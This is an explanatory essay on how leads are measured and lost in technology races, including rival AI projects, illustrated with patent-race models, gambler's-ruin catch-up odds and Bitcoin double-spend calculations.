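# Leads and Catching Up in Races Between Rival AI Projects

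## What it means to be ahead

A technology race is a contest between rival projects that want the same result and expect to gain more by reaching it first. Drug companies race for patents, governments have raced for weapons, and AI developers race to build systems that can do the work of human experts. Usually one project is ahead. Whether the others catch up depends on how far behind they are, how fast each project moves, how much they can learn from the leader, and how hard each project tries once it knows its position.

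Projects sometimes lose their lead. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, gives the example of the race to sequence the human genome. In 1998 the company Celera Genomics challenged the Human Genome Project, a public effort already under way. The public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sped up its work during 1999. By Doraszelski's account, Celera still completed a draft first, in 2000, despite starting as the underdog.

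The theory of such contests comes from the 1970s and 1980s, when economists asked how rivalry for a patent affects the speed and cost of invention. Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) gave one of the early models. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman applied the idea to AI in 2016. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) draws on both the patent and the AI models.

### Four ways to measure a lead

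In everyday talk, one AI project's "lead" over another can mean any of four things. When two projects are placed on one scale of capability, the one in front is the leader and the other is the follower, though the roles can swap. The *capability gap* is the distance between them on that scale. The *calendar lag* is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The *raw lead* is the time the follower would need to cover the gap at its present speed. The *catch-up time* is the time the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper on what it would take to pause AI development, distinguishes all four.

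Suppose the leader is 6 units ahead and both projects move 1 unit a month. The leader passed the follower's position six months ago, so the lag is six months. The follower needs six months to cover 6 units, so the raw lead is also six months. If the follower does all its own research at that steady speed, the catch-up time is six months too, and the choice of measure makes no difference.

If both projects now speed up to 10 units a month, the gap stays at 6 units, but the raw lead drops at once to 0.6 months, about 18 days. The calendar lag takes 0.6 months to fall to the same level. When the speedup begins, it has been six months since the leader was at the follower's current position. The follower then covers in 0.6 months the ground that took the leader six months, and from then on the lag stays at 0.6 months.

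The two lines on a chart of capability would look as far apart as before, but anyone who wanted to use the lead, say to test a new system before a rival had its equal, would have only a tenth as much time. If progress instead slowed to a tenth of a unit a month, the same 6 units would amount to a five-year lead. Whether the gap would stay at 6 units while research sped up tenfold depends on how strongly progress speeds up further progress.

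Catching up takes longer than the raw lead when part of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader. Suppose the follower again advances 1 unit a month, with 0.8 coming from the leader's work, through published methods, imitation or theft, and 0.2 from its own research. The raw lead is still six months, but once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy. With no copying at all, it would need 30 months to cover the 6 units. It will need less time than that because copying still helps for a while. If copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, as Gan assumes, the catch-up time is about 12 months.

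The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals, relies on the same distinction in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The group put the raw US lead over China at about 4 to 8 months, but estimated that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. It reasoned that much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distilling American models (training new models on the outputs of stronger ones). Both figures are the group's own judgement. Gan fits the model to them, so the model's match with the one-year figure is not independent support for it.

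Catch-up time can also be shorter than the lag. Gan calculates that a follower that is six months behind, copies nothing, and has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months if the leader halted. Computing power keeps growing in the model, so the follower has more of it than the leader had when making the same progress.

AI capability has no natural unit, so the size of a gap in capability depends partly on the scale used. Doubling the value of each step in the upper part of the scale, for example, also doubles a gap near the top. The calendar lag and the catch-up time do not change, because they depend only on the dates at which each project reaches a given level. This is a good reason to prefer measures in time.

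Rival projects can be good at different things, so a company may lead in one category of capability and trail in another. Who is ahead overall then depends on how much weight each category is given. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) therefore compares each developer with its best rival separately in each category, and finds that developers improve more in the categories where they lag.

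### Being ahead when discovery is a matter of luck

So far we have assumed that both projects progress steadily. But research often yields nothing for months and then a result. Economists describe this with a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet.

In the simplest case, success arrives at random at a constant rate. A project with a hazard rate of 5 percent a month has about a 45 percent chance of succeeding within a year. This is less than twelve times 5 percent because the later months only matter if the earlier ones failed. The average wait is 20 months. Because the rate is constant, a project that has gone a year without success still faces an average wait of 20 more months. Gan applies the same arithmetic to AI catastrophes, where a hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of about 11 percent over a year.

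A constant rate of success is convenient, and many of the early patent models used it, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea of a lead. It means that past work has no effect on today's chance of success, so a project with ten years behind it has the same prospects as one that started today, for the same effort. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that such a contest is not really a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead.

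For a lead to exist, past work has to count. Doraszelski builds this in by giving the hazard rate two parts. In the simplest version of the model,

h = λu + γz

where h is the hazard rate, u is the firm's current effort, z is the stock of knowledge it has built up, and λ and γ set how much each of them matters. Work done today has an immediate chance of success, and it also adds to z and so improves every later chance. The stock can shrink too, for instance when experienced staff leave. If γ is zero, knowledge is worthless and the constant-rate models come back as a special case (for any given level of effort).

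When discovery depends partly on chance, "ahead" needs a new definition. Fudenberg and colleagues call a firm behind if its expected time to discovery is longer than its rival's when both spend the same. The leader is then the favourite, but it can still lose, because a follower can make the discovery first through luck without ever drawing level in knowledge. Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish this from leapfrogging, in which the follower becomes the favourite.

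### What a race model has to specify

A model of a race needs six things: who competes, how progress happens, whether rivals can change their effort, what each rival sees, what ends the race, and what each finishing place is worth. Much of the disagreement between models comes from different choices about these six things.

There are usually two competitors, often identical except for the head start. Doraszelski's firms, for example, differ only in the knowledge they begin with. This is unrealistic, but it means that if the leading firm behaves differently, its position must be the cause. Gan models two countries, and the follower also has less computing power and learns about safety half as fast.

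Progress may be steady or random, and it may come in one leap or in stages. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of an AI race, teams must complete a set number of development rounds. Teams that skip safety precautions move faster and avoid their cost, but risk disaster. If the race takes 30 rounds at the safe speed, a team that moves one and a half times as fast finishes in the time a safe team takes to complete 20.

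Models of these races treat effort as either fixed or chosen. When effort is fixed, as in the basic example of Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm either does research at a standard pace and cost or drops out. A head start of one month then remains one month for as long as both firms stay in. When effort is chosen, a firm can work harder to close the gap, at greater cost. In Doraszelski's model, cost rises faster than effort, so doubling the effort more than doubles the cost. Firms in that model also adjust their effort at every moment to what both sides know, whereas firms in most early models commit at the outset to a spending schedule for the whole race. Researchers can study how a follower reacts to falling behind only in a model that allows such adjustment.

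A firm can respond to a rival's progress only if it knows about it. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if news of a rival's work arrives late, a follower can catch up before the leader has time to respond. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman solved their model of an AI race for three cases, in which teams know no one's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's. A rival's progress may also change a firm's view of how hard the project is. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, studied firms that are unsure of this difficulty. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, the other firm becomes less likely to win, but it also learns that the project may be easier than it had thought.

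A patent race ends with the discovery, but models of AI races differ on when the race and its danger end. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has no finish line. Each firm advances at a constant speed until it decides to stop for good, and the danger ends only when both have stopped or a disaster has wiped out everyone's profits. Gan's race has a finish line, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, but it is unclear whether the follower's project still poses a danger after the leader gets there. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a joint two-year pause leaves a 7 percent chance of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger, and a 79 percent chance if the follower's project continues to completion.

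Finally, the *prize* is what the winner gets. How hard firms compete also depends on what, if anything, the loser gets. In Doraszelski's model, the loser receives a payoff smaller than the winner's when patent protection is imperfect and the discovery can be imitated. If winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 8, only 2 is at stake. Fudenberg and Koh replace the single prize with continuous profits. Firms earn more when their own technology is better and less when their rival's is, so a lead raises a firm's profits while it lasts.

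### Equilibrium

The usual way to get a prediction is to look for an *equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

Suppose a patent is worth 10 and a research programme costs 6. A firm that does research alone earns 4. If two equal firms both do research, each wins half the time, so each expects 5, pays 6, and loses 1 on average. A firm that stays out earns nothing. If both firms do research, either would gain by leaving, and if neither does, either would gain by entering, so neither case is an equilibrium. It is an equilibrium for one firm to do research and the other to stay out, but the payoffs don't determine which firm does the research.

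An equilibrium can be an outcome that every player dislikes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms may prefer that both stop. But if each would learn only after a long delay that the other had stopped, neither gains by stopping first, so racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium.

In the patent example, the basic definition of equilibrium is too weak to guarantee that the firm with the head start is the one that stays in. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that if firms could commit in advance to doing research no matter what, there would be an equilibrium in which the leader quits and the follower carries on, because quitting is the leader's best reply to a rival that will never stop. But the follower's threat is not credible, because the follower would lose money by carrying on if the leader stayed in. They therefore admit only *subgame-perfect* equilibria, in which each firm's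 plan is still its best choice at every later point in the race, including points the firms never expected to reach.

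## The chance that a follower catches up

A follower's chances are easiest to calculate when the projects do not react to each other. If each project picks a pace at the start and keeps to it no matter who is ahead, the follower's chances depend on how fast it is compared with the leader, how large the gap is, how much luck is involved and when the race ends.

### When past work does not count

A contest between projects with constant hazard rates is a *memoryless race*. Suppose project A has a rate of a per month and project B has a rate of b. In any short stretch of time, A's chance of making the discovery is proportional to a, and B's to b. If neither makes it, they face the same contest in the next stretch. So A wins with probability a/(a + b), no matter when the discovery comes.

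A project with a discovery rate of 5 percent a month beats a project with a rate of 10 percent one time in three. The rates add up to 15 percent, so the average wait for a winner is 1/0.15, or just under seven months. Within a year, the slower project has a 28 percent chance of winning and the faster one has a 56 percent chance. In the remaining cases, neither project has made the discovery by then.

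A head start that has produced nothing leaves these odds unchanged, and this can remain true even when firms accumulate knowledge. In *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982), firms build up knowledge until one of them has enough for the invention. The amount needed is unknown and follows an exponential distribution, so each new unit of knowledge is equally likely to complete the invention if nothing has worked yet. A firm with 100 units and no success is therefore no more likely to succeed with its next unit than a newcomer is with its first. The firms' best plans depend only on the date, not on how much either side has learned. The date matters because the firms give up after a deadline.

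Economists built these models mostly to learn whether more rivals mean more research. In Loury's model, each firm pays for its whole research programme at the start, and a bigger payment buys a higher hazard rate. As the number of firms grows, each invests less, but total investment rises and the discovery comes earlier on average. Each firm also invests more than would be best for society, because it ignores how its effort reduces its rivals' chances.

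Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption and reversed the result for the individual firm, finding that each firm invests more as rivals are added. In their model, firms pay as they go and stop paying when somebody wins. Suppose a firm has a hazard rate of 5 percent a month and its rivals have a combined rate of 5 percent. It wins half the time, and the race lasts ten months on average. If new entrants raise the rivals' combined rate to 15 percent, the firm wins only a quarter of the time, but the race lasts only five months on average. The firm's expected winnings fall by half, and so do its expected costs if it pays monthly, whereas a firm that paid everything at the start saves nothing. The firm that pays monthly still has reason to do research, and more reason to hurry, because each month of delay now carries a greater risk of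 losing the prize.

Reinganum gets the same result when the winner takes everything. She considers it more realistic to assume that firms pay as they go, since a beaten firm can stop spending and would. If imitators get part of the reward, more rivals can either raise or lower each firm's effort. With perfect patents, more rivals lead to an earlier discovery in all three models, but the models differ on how much each firm spends.

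### Catching up one step at a time

A lead starts to matter once a project has several steps. Suppose each step is a small memoryless contest, with the follower completing steps at rate a and the leader at rate b. The follower is the next to complete a step with probability q = a/(a + b), and the leader is next with probability p = 1 − q. The gap shrinks by one step if the follower is next and grows by one if the leader is. The gap therefore follows a random walk, and the chance of catching up is a version of the *gambler's ruin* problem, in which a gambler bets one dollar at a time until reaching a target or going broke.

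Let r be the chance that a follower ever makes up a single step. Either it completes the next step, with probability q, or the leader does, with probability p, and then the follower has two steps to make up. Making up two steps means making up one step twice, which has probability r². So

r = q + pr²

The equation has two solutions, r = 1 and r = q/p. When the leader is faster, q/p is the right one, because the gap tends to grow and some followers never recover. A follower z steps behind has to make up one step z times over, so it draws level with probability

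(q/p)^z

If the leader takes each step with probability 0.6, a follower three steps behind catches up with probability (0.4/0.6)³, or about 30 percent. From six steps behind the chance is 9 percent, and from ten it is less than 2 percent. To take the lead, the follower has to gain one more step than the gap, so a follower three steps behind does this with probability (0.4/0.6)⁴, or about 20 percent.

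These figures are for a follower that never gives up. Ozisik and Levine (2017), in *An Explanation of Nakamoto's Analysis of Double-spend Attacks*, give the formula for one that quits after falling a further y steps behind:

(1 − (p/q)^y) / (1 − (p/q)^(y+z))

A follower that starts three steps behind and quits when it falls six behind catches up 23 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent if it never quits. If it quits only when it falls 13 behind, its chance is less than half a percentage point lower than if it never quits. Slow followers that catch up mostly do so early, through a run of luck, so persisting after a bad start adds little to their chances. In this example, successful followers catch up after an average of 15 steps, counting both sides' steps.

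The best-known use of the formula is in Bitcoin, the digital currency that Satoshi Nakamoto (a pseudonym) proposed in 2008. Bitcoin's users record payments in a chain of blocks. Computers called miners compete to add the next block by trying numbers at random until one passes a test, and the network accepts the longest chain. A buyer can try to cheat a merchant by paying, collecting the goods, and secretly building another chain in which the money went somewhere else. If the secret chain grows longer than the honest one, the payment disappears. The merchant can guard against this by waiting for several blocks to be added before handing over the goods, and Nakamoto used the formula to work out how many are enough.

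An attacker with a quarter of all computing power completes the next block with probability 1/4. From three blocks behind, it would draw level with probability (1/3)³, about 4 percent. But an attacker that starts mining when it makes the payment may already have one or two blocks, or more than three, by the time the merchant has waited for three. Nakamoto therefore calculated the probability of each number and averaged the catch-up formula over them.

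Nakamoto assumed that the honest miners take exactly the average time to produce their blocks. When they are slower, the attacker has longer to work, and *Double spend races* (Grunspan and Pérez-Marco, 2017) corrects the calculation to allow for this. By the corrected formula, the attacker's chance of drawing level after a three-block wait is about 21 percent, more than five times the figure for a known gap of three. The chance is higher because the attacker may also have produced blocks during the wait, so a merchant who counts three honest blocks does not know how far ahead the honest miners are. The correction is small in this case (Nakamoto's method gives 20 percent) but larger when the merchant wants near certainty. Against an attacker with 30 percent of the computing power, a merchant who wants the risk below 0.1 percent must wait for 24 blocks by Nakamoto's method and 32 by the corrected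 one.

Bitcoin fits this model unusually well. As Grunspan and Pérez-Marco explain, every try at a block starts from scratch, so a miner that has searched for an hour is no closer than one that has just begun. Each side's chance of completing the next block equals its share of computing power. All blocks are equally hard over short periods, because the network adjusts the difficulty only once every 2,016 blocks. A research project fits the model less well, because its steps differ in difficulty and an unfinished step may be nearly done.

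Even for Bitcoin, fixed shares of computing power are a simplification, because miners can add or withdraw machines. Ozisik and Levine find it odd that Nakamoto's attacker has an unlimited budget for continuing the race but cannot spend any of it on more computing power. An attacker that bought enough to hold more than half of the total computing power would be certain to catch up, however far behind it was.

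### Races with a finish

In the Bitcoin calculation, the follower can keep trying forever. But many races end when somebody completes a set number of steps, which helps the leader because the follower can run out of time.

Suppose the leader needs two more steps and the follower four, and they are equally fast. The race must end within five more steps in total, since by then either the leader has taken at least two or the follower at least four. We can assume they always continue for all five steps, because steps after the finish cannot change the winner. The follower then wins if it takes at least four of the five. Of the 32 equally likely sequences, the follower takes exactly four steps in five and all five steps in one, so it wins with probability 6/32, or about 19 percent.

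Suppose the follower is now twice as fast as the leader, so that it takes each step with probability 2/3. Its chance of taking exactly four of the five steps is 5 × (2/3)⁴ × (1/3), or 80/243, and its chance of taking all five is (2/3)⁵, or 32/243. The total is 112/243, about 46 percent, so the follower is still slightly more likely to lose than to win.

The effect of the finish is clearest when the two projects are equally fast. Without a finish, the follower is certain to draw level eventually, however far behind it starts, because q/p is 1 and so is every power of it. When the leader has two steps to go and the follower four, the chance that the follower draws level before the end is only 3/8. Once level, it wins half the time, so its overall chance of winning is again 6/32.

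In an endless race at equal speed, a follower is certain to catch up eventually, but the wait can be very long. A follower two steps behind has a 55 percent chance of drawing level within 10 steps, 84 percent within 100 steps, and 95 percent within 1,000 steps. A small share of races take so long that the average wait is infinite.

The same lead helps more near the finish. If the leader needs 20 steps and the follower 22, the gap is still two steps, but at equal speed the follower now wins about 38 percent of the time instead of 19. If the follower is twice as fast, it wins about 97 percent of the time instead of 46. The longer the race, the more speed matters relative to the head start. Judging how much a lead helps therefore requires some idea of how much work remains, which is hard to estimate when nobody knows where the finish is.

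The Bitcoin attack combines both kinds of race. *A Combinatorial-Probabilistic Analysis of Bitcoin Attacks* (2018) treats it as a match between two teams, the honest miners and the attackers. The first phase lasts until the honest miners have found the number of blocks that the merchant is waiting for. If the attackers have found fewer by then, they keep trying to catch up, with no time limit. For the attacker with a quarter of the computing power and a merchant who waits for three blocks, the chance of reaching three blocks before the honest miners is 10.4 percent. The chance of failing to do so but catching up later is also 10.4 percent, and together they make up the 21 percent above. The two chances are equal for any number of blocks and any attacker with less than half of the computing power, so ending the contest when the honest miners reached the merchant's number would halve the attacker's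 chance.

### A gap that drifts

Counting steps works for blocks and development rounds. For a gap measured on a continuous scale, such as a test score, a different model is more convenient. Let G be the present gap. Each month it grows by m on average, because the leader is faster, and it also varies at random around that average with variance s². If changes in different months are independent and follow a normal distribution, the follower draws level at some point with probability

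exp(−2mG/s²)

The derivation resembles the one for steps. To close a gap of 6, the follower must close a gap of 3 and then another gap of 3, so the chances multiply and the answer must have the form exp(−kG) for some number k. A follower's chance of eventual success must, on average, be the same next month as it is today, or today's figure would be wrong. If the change in the gap is normal with mean m and variance s², exp(−kG) keeps the same average only if km = k²s²/2, which gives k = 2m/s².

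If the gap is 6 units, the drift is 0.5 units a month in the leader's favour, and the monthly variance is 4, the chance that the follower ever catches up is exp(−1.5), or about 22 percent. The standard deviation is 2 units over a month and about 7 over a year, so ordinary luck can shift the gap by more than 6 units in a year.

The two ways of modelling the gap agree closely where both apply. If the projects together complete an average of one step a month, and the leader completes 60 percent of the steps, the gap has a monthly drift of 0.2 and a monthly variance of 1. For a follower three steps behind, the drifting-gap formula gives a chance of catching up of exp(−1.2), or 30.1 percent, and the step formula gives 29.6 percent.

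Often the useful question is whether the follower will catch up by some date. The chance that it draws level within t months is

Φ(−(G + mt)/(s√t)) + exp(−2mG/s²) × Φ((mt − G)/(s√t))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. For the same follower and 12 months, the first term is 4.2 percent and the second 11.2 percent, so the total is about 15 percent. The 4.2 percent is the chance that the follower is ahead on the last day of the year. The 11.2 percent covers the cases in which it drew level at some point and had fallen behind again by then. Somebody who compared the projects only at the end of the year would miss most of the occasions on which the follower caught up.

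About two thirds of the follower's total chance of catching up falls within this first year. If the follower has not caught up by then, the gap has probably grown.

Speeding up both projects equally does not change the chance that the follower ever catches up. If both start to work ten times as fast, with ten times the drift and ten times the variance per month, that chance remains 22 percent. However, the follower now has a 15 percent chance of catching up within about the first five weeks, rather than the first 12 months.

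### Several followers

A leader usually has more than one rival. If five followers each have a 20 percent chance of catching up, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. The chance that at least one catches up is therefore 67 percent, even though each follower on its own will probably fail.

Rivals chasing the same leader do not have independent chances of success, because a bad year for the leader helps all of them at once. In the memoryless race, a project with a quarter of the leader's hazard rate beats the leader one time in five. Five such projects together have 1.25 times the leader's rate, so the chance that at least one of them beats the leader is 1.25/2.25, or 56 percent. Multiplying their separate chances of failure, as if each follower faced a different leader, would put that chance at 67 percent, which is 11 percentage points too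 high.

Breakthroughs that all the followers share reduce the figure further. Suppose a discovery has a 20 percent chance of becoming available. Each follower has an 80 percent chance of catching up with the discovery and a 5 percent chance without it, so each one's overall chance is still 20 percent (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05). If the followers' outcomes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one of the five catches up is now 38 percent. In the extreme case, where all five succeed or fail together, it is 20 percent.

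In every version of the example, an average of one follower catches up. When the followers share luck, the leader stays alone in front more often, but when it loses its lead, it is more likely to lose it to several rivals at once. All five followers catch up in about one race in 15 with the shared discovery, compared with about one in 3,000 when their fortunes are independent.

A breakthrough that moves the leader and the follower forward by the same amount leaves the gap unchanged, so shared breakthroughs remove some of the luck that the follower needs. In the drifting-gap example, the variance of 4 could come from two independent projects with a variance of 2 each. If half of each project's variance instead comes from advances that both receive, the variance of the gap falls to 2, and the follower's chance of ever catching up falls from 22 to 5 percent. This assumes that the advances are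 worth the same to both. A follower that can use the leader's discoveries to close the gap has a much better chance.

### How much depends on the assumed rates

Small changes in relative speed make a large difference to all of these answers. A follower three steps behind has a 16 percent chance of catching up if it takes 35 percent of the steps, a 30 percent chance if it takes 40 percent, and a 55 percent chance if it takes 45 percent. The effect is stronger for larger gaps. From ten steps behind, the same three followers have chances of about 0.2, 2 and 13 percent.

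For the drifting gap of 6 units with a variance of 4, the results are:

| Leader's advantage per month | Follower ever catches up | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (the follower is faster) | 100% | 69% |
| 0 | 100% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 47% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 15% |
| 1 | 5% | 4% |

A forecast for the coming year is less sensitive to errors in estimating the leader's advantage than a forecast with no time limit. If an analyst estimates the advantage at 0.5 when it is really zero, the analyst will put the chance that the follower catches up within the year at 15 percent instead of 39 percent, and the chance that it ever catches up at 22 percent instead of 100 percent.

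Mistakes of that size are hard to avoid because luck makes the drift hard to estimate. If an analyst measures the gap perfectly for a year and estimates the drift from its average monthly change, the standard error is 2/√12, or about 0.58 units a month, which is larger than the drift of 0.5 in the example. A year of data could not distinguish a leader that is pulling away at one unit a month from a leader with no advantage in speed. Four years of data would halve the error, if neither project's pace changed in that time.

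Even the best single estimate of the drift can understate the follower's chance of catching up. Suppose the drift in the leader's favor is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average is 0.5, for which the table gives a 22 percent chance that the follower ever catches up. But the follower is certain to catch up if the drift is 0 and has a 5 percent chance if it is 1, so its overall chance is about 52 percent.

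## How effort changes when one rival is ahead

Real competitors respond to each other, unlike the projects in the races so far, which kept to their pace whatever their rivals did. A follower that sees it is losing may give up, or it may spend more to close the gap. A leader that expects its rival to give up has less reason to hurry. These reactions can decide a race long before either project finishes.

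### A small race, solved backwards

Two firms compete for a prize worth 10, and the loser gets nothing. They take turns, and on each turn a firm can stand still for free, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 3. A firm with no rival would always take single steps, because two single steps cost 2 and a double step costs 3. Each firm can see the other's position, and nothing in the race is random.

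One can solve such a race by working backward from the finish. A firm that has one or two steps left on its turn can win immediately. If the leader has two steps left and the follower three, and it is the follower's turn, the follower can at best pay 3 to get within one step of the finish. The leader would then take both its steps at once and win. Anything the follower spent would be wasted, so it quits.

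With the follower out of the race, the leader has no reason to rush. It takes two single steps and makes a profit of 8, instead of the 7 it would have made by rushing. The follower quit because the leader could rush, even though the leader never had to. If the leader had only 2 left to spend, the follower could safely ignore the threat of a rush. It would spend 3 to get within one step of the finish, the leader could take only a single step in reply, and the follower would win on its next turn.

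A follower one step behind can still win. When the leader has three steps left and the follower four, whoever moves first wins. If it is the follower's turn, it takes a double step, which leaves it with two steps to go and its rival with three. The old leader is now in the hopeless position and quits, and the new leader finishes in single steps for a total cost of 5. If it is the leader's turn, a single step is enough to make the follower quit.

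Economists call it *preemption* when a firm invests early enough that its rival gives up or stays out. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) solved a general version of the race in which the rivals take turns. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and any effect of competition on the winner comes only at the start.

In their model, a firm has an advantage if it is closer to the finish, values the prize more, is more patient, or makes progress more cheaply. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) explains that a firm further from the finish can still force its rival out if the rival knows that this keener firm would outdo any effort the rival would find worth making. Vickers also finds an advantage for a firm that only wants to stop its rival from winning, such as a monopolist defending its market.

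Two years earlier, Fudenberg and colleagues had reached the more extreme conclusion that an arbitrarily small head start can be enough to make the other firm drop out immediately. In their first example, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience. Both firms would lose money if both stayed until the end, but a firm with enough experience can profitably continue even against an active rival. A firm that starts a day earlier reaches that point a day earlier and never leaves after that. The other firm can foresee this, so it drops out at the beginning.

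Discovery in this example depends partly on luck, and the follower's chance of winning could be almost as good as the leader's. The follower still quits because it has no way to become the favourite. Both firms gain experience at the same rate, so the leader always has one more day of it.

### What keeps a follower in the race

The preemption result holds only if rivals can promptly see each other's progress, luck cannot change who is ahead, and the winner takes the entire prize.

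Suppose we change the prizes in the small race so that the second firm to finish receives 4. If the follower has three steps left and the leader has two, the follower can now continue in single steps and make a profit of 1, which is better than quitting. Once the follower moves within two steps of the finish, the leader now has to take its own two steps at once, because otherwise the follower could overtake it.

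To see the effect of delayed observation, suppose the firms move at the same time, so each learns of the other's move only afterwards. The leader has one step left and the follower has two. If both finish in the same round, the firm with more total steps wins, and a coin toss decides ties.

In equilibrium, both firms now choose at random, because no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the follower were sure to quit, the leader would take a single step, but then the follower could pay 3 for a double step and get an even chance of the prize, which is worth 5 on average. If the follower were sure to try this, the leader would take a double step and stay ahead, and the follower would lose its 3. The leader therefore takes the single step 60 percent of the time, which makes the follower's attempt worth 0.6 × 5 − 3 = 0. The follower quits 60 percent of the time, which makes the leader's two options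 worth 7 each. The follower draws level in 24 percent of races and wins half of those.

This is the last stage of a longer race that Fudenberg and colleagues solve in full. A follower two or more steps behind quits, and the leader slows to the pace it would choose with no rival. A follower one step behind may keep competing if the finish is close enough. When the firms are level near the finish, both rush. Halving the delay before firms see each other's work halves the largest gap at which a follower still competes, and with no delay the result is preemption again.

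Secrecy can also last until one firm announces its result. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models firms whose progress is hidden and advances at random, as when a research team improves an invention it has not yet patented. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that stronger patents do not necessarily encourage such firms to disclose their inventions.

Luck restores competition if it can change who is ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues show this by splitting a research project into two stages, a preliminary invention and then a patentable design. A firm with less experience may make the preliminary invention first, *leapfrogging* its rival to become the favourite. The old leader may then drop out.

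Such a breakthrough can become less valuable to the follower over time. A leader that has barely begun the first stage will quit when the follower completes it, but a leader with enough experience will stay because it expects to complete the stage soon itself. Later in the race, the follower may therefore still have a rival to beat after its breakthrough, which gives some followers a reason to compete hard for a while and then leave.

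### Effort when luck matters at every step

The models above include either luck or a choice of how hard to work, but not both. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), firms adjust their effort as the race unfolds, and luck affects every step. In the paper's main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes.

Vickers's thesis includes a version of this race that is simple enough to calculate. As in a tug-of-war, the first firm to get a set number of steps ahead wins the prize. Each firm's effort is its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it completes its next step, and doubling the effort quadruples the cost. In equilibrium, a leader n steps ahead works 2ⁿ times as hard as the follower.

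When the firms are level, they work equally hard. If one firm gains a one-step lead, it keeps working just as hard, but its rival works half as hard. With a two-step lead, the leader works half as hard as it did at the start, and the follower works an eighth as hard.

These reactions make a lead considerably safer. Suppose a firm wins by getting three steps ahead. If both firms always work equally hard, a firm one step ahead wins 67 percent of the time and a firm two steps ahead wins 83 percent of the time. If both firms choose their equilibrium efforts instead, those chances rise to 81 and 96 percent. Assuming fixed effort therefore overstates the follower's chances in a race of this kind.

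A tug-of-war has no finishing line, so Vickers also calculates the efforts in a race of three steps. The figures below are success rates for a prize worth 100. The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the comparisons between them matter.

| Steps the firm has left | Rival has 1 left | Rival has 2 left | Rival has 3 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 38 | 17 |
| 2 | 25 | 36 | 31 |
| 3 | 7 | 19 | 30 |

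Firms that are level raise their effort as they approach the finish, from 30 to 36 to 67. But a firm one step from winning makes an effort of only 17 if its rival has not completed any steps, down from 31 one step earlier. The follower's effort at that point is only 7, but it does not quit, whereas in the race without luck it would.

If the leader has two steps left and the follower has three, the leader wins about 77 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent if both worked equally hard.

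Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, find the same ordering in a race with two equally difficult stages, under more general assumptions about costs. Their explanation is that a firm's effort depends on the difference between what it would have after a success and what it can already expect.

Suppose the prize is worth 100. If both firms have reached the last stage, each expects 30. If only one has, the leader expects 60 and the follower 5. A success would win the leader the prize, a gain of 40, but would only bring the follower level, a gain of 25. If the follower does draw level, each firm has 70 to gain from the next success, so both work harder than before. The old leader now has more to gain because its expected payoff has fallen from 60 to 30, and the old follower has more to gain because its next success would now win the prize.

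It is less clear whether a firm speeds up or slows down when it takes the lead. It has a reason to speed up because the prize is nearer, and a reason to slow down because its rival is making less effort. Grossman and Shapiro simulated the race with a wide range of prizes, costs and discount rates. The leader usually sped up if the follower stayed in the race. The follower never increased its effort after falling behind in these simulations, and it often quit when the prize was small or the fixed cost of staying active was high. They did construct a special case in which both firms start slowly and both speed up once one is ahead, so the usual pattern does not always hold.

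### When the follower works harder

In the two-stage race, the follower has a weak incentive to exert effort because it must complete the first stage before it can win. Doraszelski's model has no such requirement. Current effort directly raises a firm's hazard rate, so even a firm with little knowledge can make the discovery at any time.

With the same expectations as in the previous example, the leader would still gain 40 from a success, but the follower would now gain 95, because its success would bring it the whole prize. The follower therefore has more reason to work hard, and in Doraszelski's model it does try to catch up, while the leader can rely on the knowledge it already has. But effort also builds knowledge for later. If the early units of knowledge were of little use and the later ones very useful, a firm with a large stock of knowledge would have an extra reason to continue.

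Which of the two models AI research resembles depends on whether a trailing project can reach the goal by its own route. If it must first reproduce most of the leader's work, its next success is worth much less.

Vickers studied a series of races in which the winner of each starts the next with better technology. Two firms bid for each new patent, then compete in the market until the next one. Whether the same firm keeps winning depends on how fiercely they compete for customers.

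Suppose firm A is one generation ahead of firm B, and the winner of the next patent will have the best technology. In the first case, the firms compete so fiercely on price that the one with the worse technology earns nothing. A would earn 8 by winning, because it would then be two generations ahead, while B would earn only 4, because it would be one generation ahead. If each firm counts only the next period's profits, A will pay up to 8 for the patent and B up to 4, so A wins and extends its lead.

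Now suppose competition is less intense, so the firm behind still makes money. A will earn 8 if it wins and 4 if it loses, so it will pay up to 4 to win. B will earn 7 if it wins and 1 if it loses, so it will pay up to 6. B therefore wins and takes the lead from A.

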